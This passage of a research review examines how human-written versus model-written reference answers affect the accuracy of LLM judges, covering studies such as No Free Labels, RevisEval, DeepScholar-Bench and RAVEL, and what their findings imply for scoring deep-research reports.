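Six models each answered the 200 questions, giving 1,200 answers. Three people labelled each answer "correct", "incorrect" or "not sure". The financial professionals labelled the answers to their own questions and shared the labelling of the MT-Bench answers with the researchers.

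Although the questions were designed to have clear answers, all three annotators agreed on whether an answer was correct or incorrect only 54 percent of the time. In one example from the labels released with *No Free Labels*, GPT-4o answered a follow-up question in a conversation about the standard deviation of a two-stock portfolio. One annotator marked the answer incorrect and the other two weren't sure. Krumdick and colleagues excluded the 14 percent of answers that had no consensus or a consensus of "not sure". This left 1,036 answers, from which they also formed 604 pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer.

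### A weaker judge with a better reference

Five of the six models also served as judges. Each graded the answers under three conditions: without a reference, with its own answer as the reference, and with the human-written reference. Prompts that included a reference stated that it was always correct. The table gives Cohen's kappa between the judge and the annotators when the judge graded one answer at a time.

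| Judge | No reference | Judge's own answer | Human-written reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.78 |
| Phi-4 | 0.27 | 0.47 | 0.72 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.38 | 0.37 | 0.63 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.24 | 0.43 | 0.63 |

Every judge did best with the human-written reference. Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open-weight model, reached 0.63 with it, well above GPT-4o's 0.47 without a reference and 0.52 with its own answer as the reference. Both models' figures barely changed with a second version of the prompt.

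The advantage was much smaller when the judge had to pick the correct answer from a pair. For this task, Krumdick and colleagues also report F1, an accuracy measure with a maximum of 1. With the human-written reference, Qwen, the weaker judge, only roughly matched GPT-4o. Qwen scored 0.85, while GPT-4o scored 0.82 without a reference and 0.86 with its own answer as the reference.

A human-written reference helped much more when the judge could not answer the question correctly itself. For questions GPT-4o had answered correctly, its kappa was 0.78 without a reference, 0.86 with its own answer as the reference and 0.92 with the human-written one. For questions it had answered wrongly, the kappas were 0.30, 0.16 and 0.83. If there were no ties, those three values would correspond to choosing the correct answer in about 65, 58 and 92 percent of pairs.

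On pairs where a judge's own answer was wrong, none of the five judges did better with that answer as the reference than with no reference, and the wrong answer may have made their verdicts worse. Phi-4, a Microsoft model, did no better than chance in either condition, but reached 0.75 with the human-written reference.

### Correctness mattered more than who wrote the reference

Comparing a judge's own answers with human-written ones mixes up the effects of authorship and correctness, because the human-written references were correct and many of the judges' answers were not. To separate the two effects, Krumdick and colleagues selected the questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly according to the human annotators, and used its answers to those questions as references for all five judges.

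| Reference | Kappa on all selected questions | Kappa when the judge's own answer was correct | Kappa when the judge's own answer was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.57 |
| GPT-4o's answer, checked by humans | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.52 |
| None | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.22 |

GPT-4o's checked answers gave about two thirds of the improvement that the human-written references did, and about 85 percent on questions that the judge itself had answered wrongly. The human-written references were still slightly ahead, but the margins of error overlap.

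Krumdick and colleagues also tried references from unrelated questions and human-written references that they had edited to contain a mistake. The unrelated references gave a kappa of 0.50, about the same as no reference. The edited ones gave only 0.21, so agreement was much lower with a plausible but wrong reference than with an irrelevant one. This supports the researchers' conclusion that correctness matters more than human authorship.

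The human-written references may keep an advantage partly because the annotators saw them while grading and were told to treat them as correct. A judge given the same reference is likely to agree with the annotator, even where the reference contains an error or leaves out a valid alternative. GPT-4o's references did not have this advantage. *HREF* avoids the problem because its annotators saw only the instruction and the two answers.

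The results don't justify using unchecked model-written references, because the test included GPT-4o's answers only where humans had confirmed that they were correct. An ordinary benchmark would also include the wrong ones, and Krumdick and colleagues did not test how well weaker judges do with all of a stronger model's answers. They recommend that researchers at least verify every model-written reference.

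### How far the results apply to research reports

The large gains in *No Free Labels* concern correctness, which is only part of a report's quality. Krumdick and colleagues excluded MT-Bench's open-ended tasks, such as writing a travel blog post about Hawaii. None of RACE's four dimensions specifically measures factual accuracy, so a candidate report's score might change little even if the reference exposed a factual mistake in it. *HREF* measured overall preference, which is closer to how people judge reports, and found gains of only a few points.

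Errors in the reference also have different effects in a long report. A short reference with the wrong result can mislead the judge about the whole question. If a reference report makes 50 independent claims, each with a 98 percent chance of being right, it has only a 36 percent chance of being free of errors. But each error affects only the parts of the grading that depend on it. Expert-written reports will contain errors too, so the useful comparison is how many errors each kind of author makes and how important they are, which neither study measured.

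The results may also depend on who provided the verdicts. The crowdworkers in *HREF* spent three minutes on each pair and had no reference to check against. If a judge used the reference to catch a factual error they had missed, its agreement with them would fall even though the judge was right. Human-written references might therefore help more when specialists provide the verdicts. Results from crowdworkers may also make judges look more reliable than they would be in expert fields. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025), an LLM's grades for models' answers in a Polish legal qualifying exam differed substantially from those of the expert examining committee.

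*No Free Labels* used specialists, but they could see the reference while grading. A test on reports would need specialists who had not seen any of the references.

The judges in both studies were models from 2023 and 2024. GPT-4o answered only 68 percent of the BFF-Bench questions correctly. Newer models would probably do better, which should make human-written references less valuable on questions of that difficulty. When GPT-4o answered correctly, using the human-written reference instead of its own answer raised its pairwise kappa by only 0.06, compared with a gain of 0.67 when it answered incorrectly. But research tasks can become harder too, and a report may depend on recent or specialised sources that even a strong judge has had no access to.

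Some evidence suggests that newer judges apply references well when the answers are short. In *AMA-Bench* (2026), a test of how well AI agents remember information over long tasks, the verdicts of the judge, Qwen3-32B, matched human labels on 92.67 percent of 300 answers. The labels again recorded only whether an answer was correct, and the annotators had access to the reference answer. Applying a reference to a report is harder, because the judge must also decide whether a difference from the reference is a mistake or a reasonable choice by another author.

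## Controlled experiments in which model-written references help the judge

Many benchmarks have no human-written references, so their designers must choose between a model-written reference and none. Shi and colleagues found that references written by a strong model made weaker judges considerably more accurate. Other researchers got good results by adapting the reference to the answer being evaluated. Most of these results are compatible with the advantage that Lyu and colleagues and Krumdick and colleagues found for human-written references, because a model-written reference can be better than none but worse than a human-written one.

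### GPT-4o's answers as references for weaker judges

Shi and colleagues used 1,385 pairs of answers for which people had chosen the better one. The largest groups were 411 pairs of summaries that followed detailed instructions, 355 pairs from *HREF*, and 319 pairs from LLMBar-Adversarial, a test in which the worse answer looks appealing but doesn't follow the instruction. GPT-4o wrote the references, and the judges were 11 less capable open-weight models. Each judge compared every pair in both orders, and accuracy is how often it chose the answer people had chosen.

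| Prompt | No reference | Judge's own answer | GPT-4o's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older prompt, from LLMBar | 72.3% | 73.3% | 74.0% |
| Prompts by Shi and colleagues | 73.7% | – | 79.1% |

With the older prompt, judges were only 0.7 points more accurate when they used GPT-4o's answers as references than when they used their own. Changing the prompt made a much larger difference. The more explicit RefEval prompt raised accuracy with GPT-4o's references from 74.0 to 79.1 percent.

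Better instructions alone also helped little. Without a reference, the new prompt was 1.4 points better than the old one, and adding a reference to the old prompt gained 1.7 points. Making both changes gained 6.8 points, so more than half of the improvement came from combining a reference with clear directions for using it.

RefMatch, the prompt based only on similarity, reached 77.7 percent, so similarity to GPT-4o's answer predicted human preference well on these pairs. The choice of data probably helped. Shi and colleagues kept only summary pairs on which all the annotators agreed, and left out *HREF*'s brainstorming and open questions, partly because such tasks are more subjective. RefEval scored 3.5 points higher than the new prompt without a reference on the summaries, the closest of these tasks to research reports, and 7.3 points higher on the *HREF* pairs.

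### The gain shrinks as the judge gets stronger

Mistral-7B, the weakest judge, improved from 61.2 percent with the new prompt alone to 69.6 percent with RefEval. Llama-3.1-70B improved only from 85.6 to 85.9, and Qwen-2.5-14B fell from 83.3 to 82.4. When GPT-4o judged with its own answers as references, RefEval raised its accuracy from 86.8 to 87.6 percent, while RefMatch lowered it to 84.6.

We would expect this pattern if the reference supplies knowledge that the judge lacks. But Shi and colleagues also tried references written by weaker models, and added knowledge can't easily explain those results.

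| Author of the reference | Llama-3.1-70B as judge | Qwen-2.5-7B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.6% | 73.5% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 85.0% | 72.6% |
| Tulu-2-7B | 83.4% | 73.1% |
| No reference | 83.2% | 71.0% |

Qwen-2.5-7B got most of its benefit from a reference by Tulu-2-7B, a model of about its own size. It may help a weak judge simply to have one reasonable attempt to compare the answers with. The differences are small, though, and the margin of error for a single judge in the main experiment was about two points. (The paper's text gives a baseline of 80.3 percent for Llama-3.1-70B, which would make the weak references look more useful. That number matches the judge's result on LLMBar-Adversarial alone, so the 83.2 in the table is probably the right comparison.)

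Using references from several strong models added little. A majority vote over the judge's verdicts with three different references was 0.8 points more accurate than its verdict with a single reference, and two more references added another 0.1 points.

Giving the judges a reference also raised the average agreement between two judges from 76.6 percent to 81.4 percent. Shi and colleagues attribute this to the shared grounding that a reference provides, but higher accuracy alone could produce a rise of this size. If the judges made their errors independently, two judges with 73.7 percent accuracy would agree on 61 percent of pairs, and two with 79.1 percent accuracy would agree on 67 percent. The actual rates are higher because the judges tend to make the same mistakes. A faulty reference could also make them agree on a wrong verdict, so agreement between judges can't replace a comparison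 with people.

### Human edits to GPT-4o's references

Shi and colleagues state that high-quality human-written references can improve even strong judges, but their evidence comes from references that GPT-4o wrote and a person edited. One of the paper's authors, an expert in language processing, revised the references for 23 of the 319 LLMBar-Adversarial pairs while seeing only the instructions, not the answers the judges would compare.

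| Judge | No reference | GPT-4o's references | GPT-4o's references after editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.4% | 86.8% | 88.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 85.3% | 86.7% | 88.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 71.0% | 79.9% | 81.8% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 80.3% | 82.8% | 84.6% |

All four judges improved by 1.6 to 1.9 points, which is five or six of the 319 pairs, or about a quarter of the pairs with an edited reference.

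The result is hard to interpret because Shi and colleagues drew the 23 pairs from those that GPT-4o had judged wrongly with its original references. Its verdicts there could hardly get worse, so almost any change to the references might have produced some improvement. The gains of the other judges are better evidence, although those judges probably got many of the same pairs wrong. A second set of edits by another model would have shown whether the improvement required a human expert.

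### Reference-guided judges in training

Shi and colleagues also used references to train two small models. Each model wrote five answers to an instruction, judged them against a reference, and was trained to prefer the best answer to the worst. DeepSeek-V3, a strong open-weight model, wrote references for 60,000 instructions for about \$40 in total. After this training, Llama-3-8B scored 73.1 on AlpacaEval, a chatbot benchmark, compared with 67.5 when it had judged its answers without references. An LLM judge also produces the AlpacaEval scores, so this result doesn't show directly that people would prefer the new answers.

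### References fitted to the candidate

A good fixed reference can still be a poor standard for a particular answer. In an example from *RevisEval* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a model has to finish a story about a two-year-old eating an apple. In the human-written ending, the child chokes at a party and spits the apple out. The model's ending was about dropping apples brought from class. People gave it 3.8. GPT-4 gave it 1, both without a reference and with the human-written ending as the reference, but gave it 3 when the reference was a corrected version of the model's own ending.

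RevisEval produces such a reference in two steps:

1. A model receives the instruction, the candidate and the criteria, and rewrites the candidate to improve it. If the candidate is already good enough, the model returns it unchanged.
2. The judge receives the original candidate, with the rewritten version as the reference, and scores the original.

To compare two candidates, the method picks one at random and has the model rewrite it, with the other as guidance. The judge uses the rewritten text as the reference for both candidates. Zhang and colleagues also tried having the model produce a single revised text from both candidates, but it tended to force them together into an illogical text. When the model rewrote each candidate separately, each reference favoured the candidate it was based on.

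The table gives the Spearman correlation between human ratings and GPT-4's scores on four kinds of task. The correlation pools all the outputs in a dataset, so unlike report-level agreement, it also reflects differences between tasks.

| Task | No reference | Human-written reference | Fitted reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.41 |
| Translations | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Descriptions of data | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.51 |
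| Story endings | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| Average | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.43 |

Human-written references have the lowest average only because they did so badly on story endings. Without that task, they would average slightly higher than no reference. Zhang and colleagues also trained a small Llama model as a judge. With that judge, human-written references beat fitted ones on every task except story endings, where the correlation fell to 0.10. The experiment is good evidence that a single fixed reference can mislead a judge when many different answers are acceptable, but weak evidence that human-written references are worse in general.

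Similarity between the reference and the candidates seems to explain much of this. Zhang and colleagues measured it with BERTScore and found an average of 65 for human-written translations and 13 for human-written story endings. Using the translations as references raised the judge's Kendall correlation with people by 20 percent, while using the story endings lowered it by 26 percent. Good translations of a sentence have to convey the same meaning, so a candidate's difference from the reference may well be an error, whereas good story endings can differ in almost everything. If the reference is a corrected version of the candidate, most of the differences are corrections, so they show the judge where the candidate is wrong.

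The extra computation does not explain the benefit. When Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4 judge three times without a reference and took the majority verdict, its accuracy on LLMBar was 74.9 percent, compared with 79.0 percent with fitted references.

When the judge was weak, the strength of the model that wrote the reference mattered more than whether the reference was fitted. Across three sets of human preferences, the trained Llama judge averaged 59.9 percent accuracy without a reference. With ordinary answers as references, its accuracy rose to 65.1 percent when Llama wrote them and 68.8 percent when GPT-4 did. With fitted references, it was 65.9 percent for Llama's and 70.4 percent for GPT-4's.

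### When the reference keeps the candidate's mistakes

A rewritten candidate answer makes a good reference only if the rewriting removes its errors. In one example in *RevisEval*, a candidate answer gave 15 degrees Celsius as 77 degrees Fahrenheit, and the model corrected it to 59. If the model had missed the mistake, the reference would have matched the wrong answer.

Zhang and colleagues argue that an error left in the rewritten text does little harm. Suppose one candidate contains an error and two good passages, while the other contains the same two passages and a third good one. If the rewritten text keeps the error and all three good passages, it is equally close to both candidates, so the judge is no worse off than without a reference.

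This assumes that a misleading reference affects the judge only through its similarity to the candidates. But the judge's prompt describes the reference as reliable, so the judge may accept the error as correct and mark down the better candidate for leaving it out. Krumdick and colleagues found that references with a deliberate mistake gave much lower agreement than no reference. The argument also doesn't cover a candidate that the judge scores alone. If the model returns that candidate unchanged as the reference, with an error it missed, the candidate will match its reference perfectly.

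Results on factual questions are mixed. On JudgeBench, where each pair has one correct answer and one wrong one, fitted references raised GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy from 52.6 to 63.7 percent. Its accuracy on the mathematics questions fell from 69.6 to 64.3 percent, apparently a difference of only three pairs out of 56. On GPQA, which consists of graduate-level science questions, fitted references raised its accuracy by just 0.6 points.

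The method would be harder to apply to research reports. A model that rewrites a candidate report without reading its sources is unlikely to notice if the report misrepresents one. Each candidate would also get a different reference, so a scoring formula like RACE's would no longer compare all candidates with the same text. A candidate could even score close to 50 only because the model had found little to change.

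### The judge's own answer as the reference

The easiest model-written reference to produce is the judge's own answer, but on difficult questions it can be worse than no reference. Zhang and colleagues found that it lowered accuracy on the GPQA pairs from 68.6 to 55.8 percent for GPT-4-Turbo and from 69.4 to 60.3 percent for GPT-4o.

Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do Before You Judge*, examined how a judge's verdicts depend on its own knowledge. They had 11 models answer questions from 21 tasks and then decide whether other models' answers were correct. The judges did better on questions they could answer themselves, but this result was partly misleading because all of them called answers correct too often, and the other models' answers to easier questions usually were correct.

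To remove this effect, Lin and colleagues used a partial correlation. Let $G$ record whether the judge answered a question correctly, $J$ whether its verdict was right, and $A$ whether the candidate's answer was correct. If $r_{GJ}$ is the ordinary correlation between $G$ and $J$, and the other pairs use the same notation, then

$$r_{GJ\mid A} = \frac{r_{GJ} - r_{GA}\,r_{JA}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{GA}^2)(1-r_{JA}^2)}}.$$

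Lin and colleagues measured how strongly a judge's ability to answer questions correlates with its ability to judge answers, holding the correctness of the candidate's answer constant. When the judge simply reasoned step by step, the correlation was below 0.3 in 25 of 33 combinations of judge and dataset. When the judge used its own answer as the reference, the correlation was above 0.5 in 22 of the 33, and the average was about 0.35 higher.

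A higher correlation means that the verdicts depended more on whether the judge's own answer was right, not that they improved. On MMLU Pro, a collection of difficult multiple-choice questions, the self-written reference beat step-by-step judging only for models that answered more than about half of the questions correctly. Lin and colleagues expect this threshold to vary between datasets, and they warn that a judge may reject a correct answer because it differs from the judge's own wrong answer. They tested only verdicts on single answers, not comparisons between two.

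When a judge has a correct reference from another source, its accuracy depends little on whether it can answer the question itself. In *Reference-Guided Verdict* (2024), models that had answered a question wrongly could still judge answers to it accurately when given a reference answer.

### Reconciling the results

The experiments differ partly in what they compare. Shi and colleagues mostly compared a strong model's references with no reference, while Lyu and colleagues compared human-written references with GPT-4-Turbo's. Shi and colleagues could have compared human-written and model-written references directly on the *HREF* pairs, which come with human-written answers, but they used GPT-4o's references there too.

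How much a reference helps also depends partly on how strong its writer is relative to the judge. GPT-4o's references helped Mistral-7B far more than they helped GPT-4o itself. The results of *No Free Labels* are consistent with this: human-written references had a large advantage over the judges' own answers but only a small one over GPT-4o's verified answers.

Prompt wording may also have made references look less useful in *HREF* than they can be. On the *HREF* pairs that Shi and colleagues used, their 11 judges averaged 77.3 percent accuracy with *HREF*'s own prompt and no reference. Adding GPT-4o's references to that prompt raised the average to 79.2 percent, a gain similar to what most judges in *HREF* got from human-written references. With RefEval, the average reached 82.7 percent. Human-written references might also do better with RefEval, but the comparison between the two studies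 is rough because Shi and colleagues used different judges and only five of *HREF*'s 11 categories.

The type of task determines which weakness of a reference matters most. A wrong reference can be worse than none on a factual question, while on an open-ended question even a good reference, whether written by a person or a model, can do harm by taking a different approach from the answer being judged. In *RevisEval*, using GPT-4's own answers as references raised its accuracy as a judge by 7.3 points on LLMBar, where instructions tend to have one precise answer, but lowered it by 3.2 points on the more open-ended AlpacaFarm.

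Research reports combine both types of task. An expert-written report could help a judge check a market estimate or a clinical trial result, but mislead it about which subtopics a good report must cover. RefEval's instruction to discourage extra content would make that problem worse, so a prompt for judging reports would need to treat contradicting the reference differently from adding to it.

The strength of a report's author also depends on more than the underlying model. Gemini Deep Research searched the web before writing RACE's references, so they can contain information that the judge would not have produced from memory. They may therefore help the judge more than GPT-4o's own answers helped GPT-4o, even though RACE's judge and references also come from the same model family. An expert's advantage should be greatest where searching is not enough, for example when the evidence is unpublished,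 or when published sources conflict and it takes experience to know which one to trust.

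## Benchmarks built on expert-written material, and how well they match expert judgment

The search found no study that scores the same research reports against both a model-written and an expert-written reference and checks both sets of scores against expert judgment. It covered only preprints since June 2025, so one may exist. In the closest experiment, from *CompareDR*, Wu and colleagues applied RACE and methods based largely on expert-written criteria to the same revised reports. Neither approach detected changes in quality much better than chance. Other studies give some evidence that expert material helps a judge, but none tested model-written material in the same role.

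### Two kinds of benchmark on the same revised reports

Wu and colleagues took one existing report for each of their 40 tasks and had an AI system write three revisions: one better, one worse and one of equal quality. Three reviewers assessed the editing plans beforehand, and people then confirmed that each revision had turned out as planned. A scoring method was right about a revision if it scored the better one higher than the original, the worse one lower, or the equal one about the same.

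One method was RACE with a Gemini-written reference for each task. The other was the method from the task's original benchmark. For 34 of the 40 tasks, this second method used criteria based on expert work. Experts wrote the criteria for the 12 ResearchRubrics tasks, and the criteria for the 22 DeepResearch Bench II tasks came from expert-written articles. The remaining six tasks came from the original DeepResearch Bench, so both methods used a model-written reference for them.

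| Type of revision | RACE with a Gemini-written reference | Original benchmarks' methods |
|---|---|---|
| Better | 12 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Worse | 20 of 40 | 16 of 40 |
| Equal | 17 of 39 | 6 of 39 |
| All | 41.2% | 36.1% |

Random guessing would be right a third of the time. Both results are poor, even though Wu and colleagues gave each method the tie threshold that worked best on these same revisions. Their own method classified 64.7 percent of the revisions correctly, so the changes were detectable.

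RACE's lead comes entirely from the revisions of equal quality. On the 80 revisions that were better or worse, the original benchmarks' methods were right 37 times and RACE 32 times. A checklist can easily give equally good reports different scores by accident. DeepResearch Bench II has about 71 criteria per task, so a single changed verdict moves a report's score by about 1.4 points out of 100, while scores had to be within 0.1 points to count as a tie. RACE's overall lead of six revisions could also be due to chance.

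The test probably disadvantaged the expert-based criteria, because the revisions mostly changed a report's analysis, presentation and degree of caution, and kept its facts and topics. A criterion that checks for a particular fact would score the report the same before and after revision. RACE also used GPT-5.5 as its judge, while the 34 tasks with expert-based criteria used the older Gemini 2.5 Pro. The experiment therefore can't show which kind of author writes the better reference.

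Wu and colleagues also compared the original benchmarks' methods with human preferences on 80 pairs of reports. These methods matched 51 of the preferences (63.75 percent). GPT-5.5 matched 67 (83.75 percent) when it compared the two full reports without a reference.

The published results don't separate the benchmarks, but they do show that the plain comparison did better than the expert-based criteria on the tasks that had such criteria. These criteria applied to 68 of the 80 pairs. Even if all 51 matches were among those 68, the rate would be 75 percent. The plain comparison must have matched at least 55 of the same 68 pairs, or 81 percent.

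This result is a reason not to assume that expert-based criteria guarantee a close match with human judgment, but the evidence is thin. One member of the project team supplied all 80 preferences by comparing two reports at a time, as GPT-5.5 did, whereas the checklists scored each report separately. The result also depends on how ties are weighted. Macro-F1 gives equal weight to wins for the first report, wins for the second and ties, so the seven ties count as much as all the wins for one side. On macro-F1, the two approaches scored almost the same, at 0.59 and 0.60, which implies that the original methods recognised ties that the plain comparison missed.

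### Criteria extracted from expert-written articles

Ruizhe Li and the five researchers behind DeepResearch Bench later built DeepResearch Bench II, in which the judge checks each report against a list of criteria instead of comparing it with a Gemini report. According to the *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* (Meituan LongCat Team, 2026), the benchmark has 132 tasks based on expert-written articles and 9,430 criteria in total. The criteria were extracted automatically from the articles, then went through self-evaluation, manual revision and expert review.

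Expert review can establish that each criterion is clear and correct, but the total score may still not match experts' preferences. If one report satisfies 50 of 71 criteria by listing facts, and another satisfies 45 but explains how the facts fit together, an expert might well prefer the second. To find out how often this happens, researchers have to compare total scores with experts' judgments of whole reports.

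RACE has a model write the criteria. Han and colleagues object that a model's list may miss what matters most in an expert report, and that it is hard to compare an agent's strengths across tasks when the criteria change from task to task. The second objection applies equally to DeepResearch Bench II, where experts reviewed the criteria but each task still has its own list.

In *DRBench Pro*, Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026) point out that relying on experts makes it difficult to cover more fields, so they had Claude Opus 4.8 write criteria from Wikipedia articles and the links between them. This produced 44,102 criteria for 144 tasks, or about 306 per task, more than four times as many as in DeepResearch Bench II. Their judge's verdicts on these criteria agreed closely with human labels (macro-F1 of 0.893).

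That result shows that the judge applied the criteria much as people did, but not that the criteria were the right ones. People and a judge can easily agree that a report omits a fact, even if no expert would care that it's missing. The same limitation applies to expert-written criteria. In *FinResearchBench II* (2026), for example, LLM judges agreed with financial analysts on 84.8 percent of individual verdicts, while analysts agreed with each other on 81.1 percent. These figures alone don't show that analysts would prefer the reports with higher total scores.

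The two kinds of benchmark can rank the same agent first. The LongCat team reports that its own agent came first among four on the original DeepResearch Bench (by 0.30 points), DeepResearch Bench II (by 3.17) and ResearchRubrics (by 5.62). The original benchmark's formula compresses high scores, which may explain part of the difference in margins. There are no human ratings of the same reports, so the agreement doesn't show that any of the three rankings is right.

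### Human-written sections as rivals and checklists

*DeepScholar-Bench* (Patel, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) uses human-written references in all three roles: as a rival, as background and as a source of criteria. An agent receives a research paper's abstract, searches for sources and writes the related-work section, which explains how the paper relates to earlier research. The reference is the section that the paper's own authors wrote. The main version covers 63 computer science papers from April to June 2025, all marked as accepted at conferences.

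The reference enters the scoring in several ways:

- For organisation, GPT-4o compares the agent's section with the human-written one and chooses the one that is better structured.
- For relevance, GPT-4o reads the human-written section as background and decides whether the sources the agent cited belong in it.
- For factual coverage, a model extracts "nuggets", or essential facts, from the human-written section. GPT-4.1 then checks how many of them the agent included.
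- For coverage of sources, a model identifies which of the authors' citations are essential, and a program counts how many of those the agent cited. Agents therefore lose nothing for omitting a source that another could replace.

OpenAI's agent had a win rate of 85.7 percent against the human-written sections on organisation, yet it included only 39.2 percent of the nuggets and 18.7 percent of the essential sources taken from them. If a benchmark only compared reports with these sections head to head, its scores would miss most of the expert knowledge the sections contain.

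Lyu and colleagues did not establish whether people share LLM judges' preference for model-written text. In Patel and colleagues' human check, annotators also preferred the AI-written section in about 71 percent of comparisons, so a judge's preference for well-organised AI writing is not necessarily a bias.

The low nugget scores are harder to interpret. When Patel and colleagues gave one of their own systems all the essential sources, it included only 52.8 percent of the nuggets. They conclude that AI systems struggle to identify important facts even with good sources. But some of the shortfall may reflect differences in what authors choose to include, which a second human-written section for each paper would reveal.

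Eleven computer science PhD students provided more than 300 annotations for the human check. The table compares their majority verdicts with the judge's. The last two columns are calculated from the published breakdown of the verdicts.

| Judgment | Agreement | Agreement from always giving the most common human answer | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which section is better organised | 71.43% | 71.43% | 0.48 |
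| Whether a nugget is vital | 83.33% | 66.67% | 0.63 |
| Whether a cited source is essential | 65.9% | 50.0% | 0.32 |

On organisation, the judge agreed with the annotators no more often than it would have by always choosing the AI-written section. It did distinguish the sections, though, and disagreed with the annotators only by declaring a tie when they had a preference. Its prompt didn't allow ties, so a tie probably means that its choice changed when the order of the sections was reversed.

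The sample for organisation may also be very small. All the published percentages are multiples of one seventh, which fits a sample of seven comparisons or a small multiple of seven. With only seven comparisons, the true agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from 29 to 96 percent.

The judge missed almost half of the sources that the annotators considered essential, so an agent could find one of these sources and receive no credit for it. This weakness comes from the model that turned the reference into criteria, not from the human authors. Even when experts write the reference, the scores depend on how well a model extracts what matters from it.

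The annotators did not judge which section was better overall, and the study had no version with model-written references. It therefore tests individual parts of a benchmark based on human writing, but not whether human writing made the scores more accurate.

### Expert guidance for each task

DEER gives better evidence about expert input, because Han and colleagues added that input to the judge's prompt in stages. Its 50 tasks come from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult questions with known answers. An expert in the relevant field rewrote each question as a request for a report and removed anything that gave away the answer. The expert then listed what an adequate report should contain, as statements a judge could check. A second expert from the same field reviewed the list. This guidance is closer to a marking scheme than to a reference report.

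All the tasks also share a rubric of 101 items. A panel of experts drew it up from 80 existing standards for reports and academic papers, and ten experts from different fields reviewed the broader criteria behind it.

Two experts in the relevant field rated each of 45 reports. Han and colleagues compared the experts' ratings with the judge's scores under four prompts: a plain one, one with general dimensions of quality, one with the detailed rubric, and one with both the rubric and the guidance for the task. The detailed rubric alone lowered the correlation with the experts, while the prompt with both had the highest correlation of the four.

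Experts wrote both the rubric and the guidance, so expert authorship alone didn't improve the scores. Unlike the rubric, the guidance contained knowledge about the particular task. A judge without specialist knowledge can follow a general instruction to look for errors in reasoning but still not know which step in a proof or diagnosis is likely to be wrong. A long general rubric may also distract the judge with items that matter little for the task. In RACE, criteria written for each task gave slightly better agreement than fixed criteria, even though a model wrote them.

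The experiment still doesn't show that the guidance had to come from a person. The experts worked from the exam's answers and explanations, and a model with the same material might have written equally useful guidance. *No Free Labels* raised the same possibility about reference answers. A fifth version with model-written guidance would have tested this.

The sample is also small, at 45 reports. If the true correlation between a judge and the experts were 0.6, a random sample of this size could easily give anything from about 0.37 to 0.76. Comparing four prompts on the same reports removes some of this uncertainty, but small differences between the prompts would still be unreliable.

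Expert guidance may be less useful for other kinds of tasks. These tasks come from questions chosen for their difficulty, where a judge is especially likely to lack the necessary knowledge. Guidance might help less in judging a market overview, because the judge could assess more of the report without it and experts might disagree about what the report should contain.

### Removing a mostly human-written reference

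Removing the reference had a far larger effect in a study of shorter texts than in RACE. *RAVEL* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on filling a gap in a text, revising a draft, expanding an outline, and writing a complete text from a short instruction. The models had no web search, and the references for complete texts averaged fewer than 1,900 words or characters, so these tasks are much simpler than writing a research report.

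Feng and colleagues drew their references from professional writing, including fiction, essays, reports and contracts. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 rate the texts and discarded those that scored below 4 out of 5. They then had three models attempt the same tasks and compared the results blind with the human texts. In 10.5 percent of cases, a model's version was better and replaced the human text as the reference.

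Thirty-six annotators with a background in writing rated texts by nine models. The judge, GPT-5.2, scored pairs of these texts. The table shows how often it gave the higher score to the text the annotators had rated higher.

| Judge's prompt | Filling a gap | Expanding an outline | Revising a draft | Complete text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full prompt | 88% | 88% | 90% | 92% |
| Without the rubric | 76% | 78% | 74% | 72% |
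| Without the reference | 72% | 64% | 64% | 56% |

For complete texts, removing the reference lowered agreement from 92 to 56 percent, which is little better than chance. All the rates are consistent with a sample of 50 pairs per task, and if so, the drop amounts to 18 pairs, too many to be explained by sampling error. The reference also mattered more than the rubric on every task, whereas in RACE the criteria appeared to matter more than the reference.

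Feng and colleagues wrote the instructions to fit the references, which may explain part of the difference. They took a finished text, identified its topic and the requirements of its genre, and wrote an instruction that the text would satisfy. Each reference therefore fit its task unusually well, an advantage that a report written in response to a research question would not have.

The prompt without a reference may also have been unfairly weak, because Feng and colleagues made it by removing the reference part from a prompt designed to use one. A prompt written from the start for judging without a reference might have done much better than 56 percent.

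*RAVEL* is therefore good evidence that a carefully selected reference can help a strong, recent judge. It provides little evidence about the value of human authorship, because it had no set of entirely model-written references. In 10.5 percent of cases a model's text replaced the human one, which suggests that the researchers cared more about a reference's quality than about who wrote it.

### Why agreement rates from different benchmarks cannot be ranked

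*DeepScholar-Bench*, which uses human-written references, reports 71.43 percent agreement on organisation. Du and colleagues obtained almost the same figure, 71.33 percent, for RACE with model-written references. This similarity does not mean that the two kinds of reference work equally well.

Patel and colleagues measured agreement about organisation alone, while Du and colleagues used experts' overall scores. Each pair in *DeepScholar-Bench* contained an AI-written section and the human-written reference, so a judge could match most of the human verdicts by always choosing the AI-written section. Judges couldn't do this in RACE's test because both reports in each pair came from AI agents.

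How ties are counted could completely change the comparison. If each of the judge's ties in *DeepScholar-Bench* counted as half a match, the same verdicts would give 86 percent agreement on organisation instead of 71. The raters also differed, with computer science PhD students in one study and people from many fields in the other. RACE's figure is based on 300 pairs of reports, while *DeepScholar-Bench*'s may be based on as few as seven.

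The rate at which a judge agrees with experts depends on how researchers define the human verdict, even when the judge and the reports are the same. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), five experts compared each of ten pairs of AI-written research reports. The judge agreed with 68 percent of the experts' individual choices, and with the majority choice on eight of the ten pairs, or 80 percent. Two experts agreed with each other 58 percent of the time.

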